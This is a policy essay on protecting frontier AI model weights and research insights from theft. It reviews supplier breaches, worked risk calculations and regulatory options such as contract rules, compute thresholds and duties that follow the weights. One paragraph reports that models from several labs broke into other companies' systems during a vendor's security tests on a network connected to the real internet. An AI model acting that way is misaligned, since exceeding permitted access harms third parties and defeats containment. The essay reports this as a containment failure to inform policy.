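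The stolen data may then have helped outsiders reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group guessed where to find the model partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the vendor's environment.

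The group could use Mythos, but nobody reported that it had copied the weights. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum had got in, China already had too, but he offered no evidence. He argued more convincingly that although Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

Companies that host models are also targets. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's blog post, describes an October 2026 incident in which someone misused the internal credentials of Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced an exposure of their own data to that incident. None of these incidents was a reported theft of a frontier model's weights, so they are stronger evidence that attackers can get in through suppliers than that they can reach the weights that way.

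A simple calculation shows how much one weak holder could matter. Suppose a developer and two cloud companies each have a full copy of a model, and each has a 2 percent chance of having it stolen in a given year. A testing company that is not on the government's list then receives a fourth copy, and its chance is 20 percent. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that a theft from one holder does not change the chance of a theft from another.

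| Holders | Calculation | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 2% | 1 − 0.98³ | 5.9% |
| Three at 2%, one at 20% | 1 − 0.98³ × 0.80 | 24.7% |
| Three at 1%, one at 20% | 1 − 0.99³ × 0.80 | 22.4% |
| Four at 2% | 1 − 0.98⁴ | 7.8% |

Halving the risk at all three listed companies reduces the total by only about 2 percentage points, while bringing the testing company up to their standard reduces it by 17. Taking back the testing company's copy would bring the total back to 5.9 percent, and the developer could let the testers work on its own computers instead.

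The assumption of independence leaves out at least two effects. Thieves choose their targets, so if the testing company improves its security, some of them will turn to the other three, and the real benefit will be smaller than the table shows. A breach at one company can also make the next breach easier, as the Mercor data reportedly did for the group that gained access to Mythos.

Companies that share a supplier can be breached together. Suppose all four holders use the same software library, and there is a 3 percent chance each year that an attacker will use it to steal the weights. If each holder also has its own separate risk of 2 percent, the chance that the weights are stolen in a given year is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98⁴, or about 10.5 percent. Better security at each company would not remove the 3 percent risk from the shared library.

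A shared weakness can also lower the total risk. If the 2 percent risk at each of the first three holders came entirely from the same flaw, the chance of at least one theft would be 2 percent instead of 5.9 percent. The thief might then get three copies at once, but for weights that is hardly worse than getting one.

AI developers share suppliers. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other companies' systems during security tests run by one such supplier, Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed all the incidents were part of the same issue. According to OpenAI, the models had been told that the exercise was simulated, but the test environment was connected to the real internet. This was a failure to contain models, not a theft, but anyone who counted it as four separate failures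 would have misjudged both the cause and the remedy.

Irregular told the developers about the incidents in late July, and they disclosed them separately over seven weeks. Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A rule requiring only developers to report incidents would have left the government to work out the connection between them. Requiring the testing company to report could have revealed the connection sooner.

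### Firms that can refuse the contract

The Defense Department could demand Level 3 because firms wanted its contracts. Mitch and colleagues point out that a company can avoid the rules for classified work by giving up that work, whereas a nuclear plant cannot operate without a license. A small contractor whose main customer is the Navy has little choice but to comply, while a developer with billions of dollars in commercial revenue could realistically give up defense work.

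Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year from government contracts and expects the strictest security to cost it $1 billion a year. It would lose money by complying, so it would have a good reason to give up the contracts. The government would then lose access to its model, and the model would be no safer. An agency that foresees this will be tempted to require less security. Contracts can work well for imposing cheaper measures, but they are a weak way to impose very expensive ones on companies that do not depend on government business.

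Contractors can also often charge the cost to the government. A law that imposed similar duties on AI developers would not automatically reimburse them. They could raise their prices, but competitors the law didn't cover would not have to. Mitch and colleagues warned that strict rules could slow even wealthy US developers and give foreign ones, such as those in China, an advantage.

The government could pay for part of the security work, for instance by vetting staff or helping to build secure data centers. The public would get much of the benefit, so the argument for public money is similar to the one for reimbursing a contractor. The argument is weaker where the same security protects a company's trade secrets, which the company should be willing to protect at its own expense.

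### A list that ages

A submarine sensor may stay in service for decades, and its drawings can remain sensitive for as long, whereas a frontier model can lose its lead within months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by some months. The Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. By early December, the model led the open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

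The government would therefore have to remove models from its list once free models matched them, and also add new developers. The Defense Department's experience is discouraging, since it had trouble even getting its 2019 list of critical programs to the offices that needed it.

A threshold based on computing power avoids naming companies, but it also becomes outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^25. A law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would not cover the newer model, even though that model would be just as capable.

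Lowering the threshold over time would fix this but cover more and more developers. The right choice depends on the government's goal. If it wants to preserve a lead over foreign rivals, it can cover only the few best models and update the list as better ones appear. If it wants to keep a specific dangerous ability from people who would misuse it, it has to cover every model with that ability. That list will grow until open-weight models have the ability too, after which securing weights can no longer contain it.

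New developers also need time to prepare. Special buildings and staff vetting can take years, so a company that first learns it is covered when it reaches the frontier will start preparing too late. Universities made the same complaint in 2019 about requirements that might appear shortly before they signed a contract. A regulator could warn developers when they are, say, two years from the threshold, although it would sometimes misjudge their pace.

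### Research ideas that leave without the weights

A thief can benefit from a developer's work without stealing the model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better way to clean training data, a change in a model's structure, or a way to run a finished model more efficiently. A thief can use a stolen insight in every model they train afterward, though it doesn't give them a working model right away, as stolen weights would.

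A thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen idea, but one who lacks them could sell the idea to someone who has them. Better algorithms helped the Chinese company DeepSeek train models that competed with leading US ones on several tests, using about a tenth of the computation. DeepSeek still needed a lot of computing power, however. Its reported training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

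Insights are much harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but insights are in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. The SL5 draft's limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would therefore protect weights much better than insights. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need months to copy the weights, but only half a second to copy a 50-kilobyte description of how to train the model. A researcher could also explain the main idea in conversation.

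Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal insights, most of them carried over from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six new ones include questioning researchers in casual conversation, learning from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts consulted for the study consistently ranked spying through people as the most serious threat. The experts' ratings are judgments about what is feasible, and the study did not test any developer's defenses.

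The contractor rules cover more than most proposals for AI do. CUI is a category of information, so an email explaining a sensor's design needs protection just as the drawing does, whereas a rule about model weights would not cover an email explaining how to train the model. But even the contractor rules mainly protect computer systems, and they do little to stop an engineer from describing a design from memory.

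The strictest measures against such leaks would interfere with ordinary research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have a developer at the second-highest level review employees' publications, restrict their international travel and require them to report certain relationships. Universities objected to intrusive measures in 2019, and AI researchers could reasonably object too, particularly when the measures restrict ideas that would help science if they spread. Some ideas are also not worth protecting this way, because a competitor will discover them independently within weeks.

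A developer need not protect its weights and insights at the same level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that it might choose Level 4 for its weights and Level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The two lowest levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as encrypting laptops, sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and following proper procedures when employees leave. Level 3 adds formal labels for sensitive documents and a program to detect disloyal insiders, and starts to slow people down. These differences support requiring much more than the minimum for weights and moderate protection for insights.

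### A baseline for the sector, or duties that follow the weights

The government could combine a baseline for the whole AI sector with a strict top tier, as the Defense Department tried to do. The best argument for this is that attackers often get in through basic failures at companies that nobody considers critical. A baseline could reach data suppliers, hosts and testing companies as well as developers. It would also prepare smaller developers for the top tier, because a company that already tracks who uses its systems and where it keeps its data will have fewer security changes to make when its models become dangerous.

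Mitch and colleagues found that industries with many interdependent firms had adopted common rules for similar reasons. One careless utility can endanger an entire electricity grid. North American utilities followed voluntary standards for years, but some did not fully comply. After the largest blackout, in 2003, Congress passed a law that led to mandatory standards. AI developers are less interdependent than utilities, since a theft from one does not shut down the others. But they share suppliers, and each may hesitate to spend on security if its competitors do not.

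Under this approach, objections to the broad tier can also halt the narrow one. Small firms' complaints about the cost of CMMC mainly concerned the baseline, but the Department's suspension also stopped Level 3. Congress could reduce this risk for AI by putting the tiers in separate laws, with separate inspectors and budgets. It would also have to keep the baseline cheap and decide which companies belong to the sector, since thousands train small models that no foreign state would want to steal.

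The duties could also attach to the weights, so that anyone who holds a covered model must protect it to the same standard. The US program for chemical plants worked this way. According to Mitch and colleagues, it covered companies that manufactured, stored or transported high-risk chemicals, and set 18 standards for what their security had to achieve. An equivalent rule for AI would apply to the developer, the cloud company and the tester.

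Such a rule would cover the fourth holder in the earlier calculation. It would also give a developer a reason to make fewer copies, because every new holder would need expensive security. Level 3 lacked this feature, since a subcontractor holding the same drawing as the main contractor could remain at Level 2. If a developer sold its model or went bankrupt, the duty would pass to whoever received the weights.

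The burden would fall mainly on small organizations with a good reason to hold a model, such as independent evaluators. Few could afford SL5, and if they stopped testing models, developers would face less outside scrutiny. Developers could solve this by giving evaluators secure access instead of a copy, but the evaluators would then depend on the company they were supposed to check. The government might have to guarantee that access by law.

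Someone would also have to decide which weights were covered and keep a record of every copy. An independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated the chemical program's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and the program's legal authority expired in 2023. Without regular revision, a rule for AI would become useless in far less than ten years.

Of the approaches considered here, duties that apply wherever the weights are held probably fit the risk of weight theft best, because they cover the places where a thief could copy the model. They would not have covered Mercor, which supplied data, or the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source libraries. They would also do little to protect research insights, since nobody can keep a register of everyone who knows an idea. A modest baseline for developers and their main suppliers would protect insights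 better, but it would cover many more firms.
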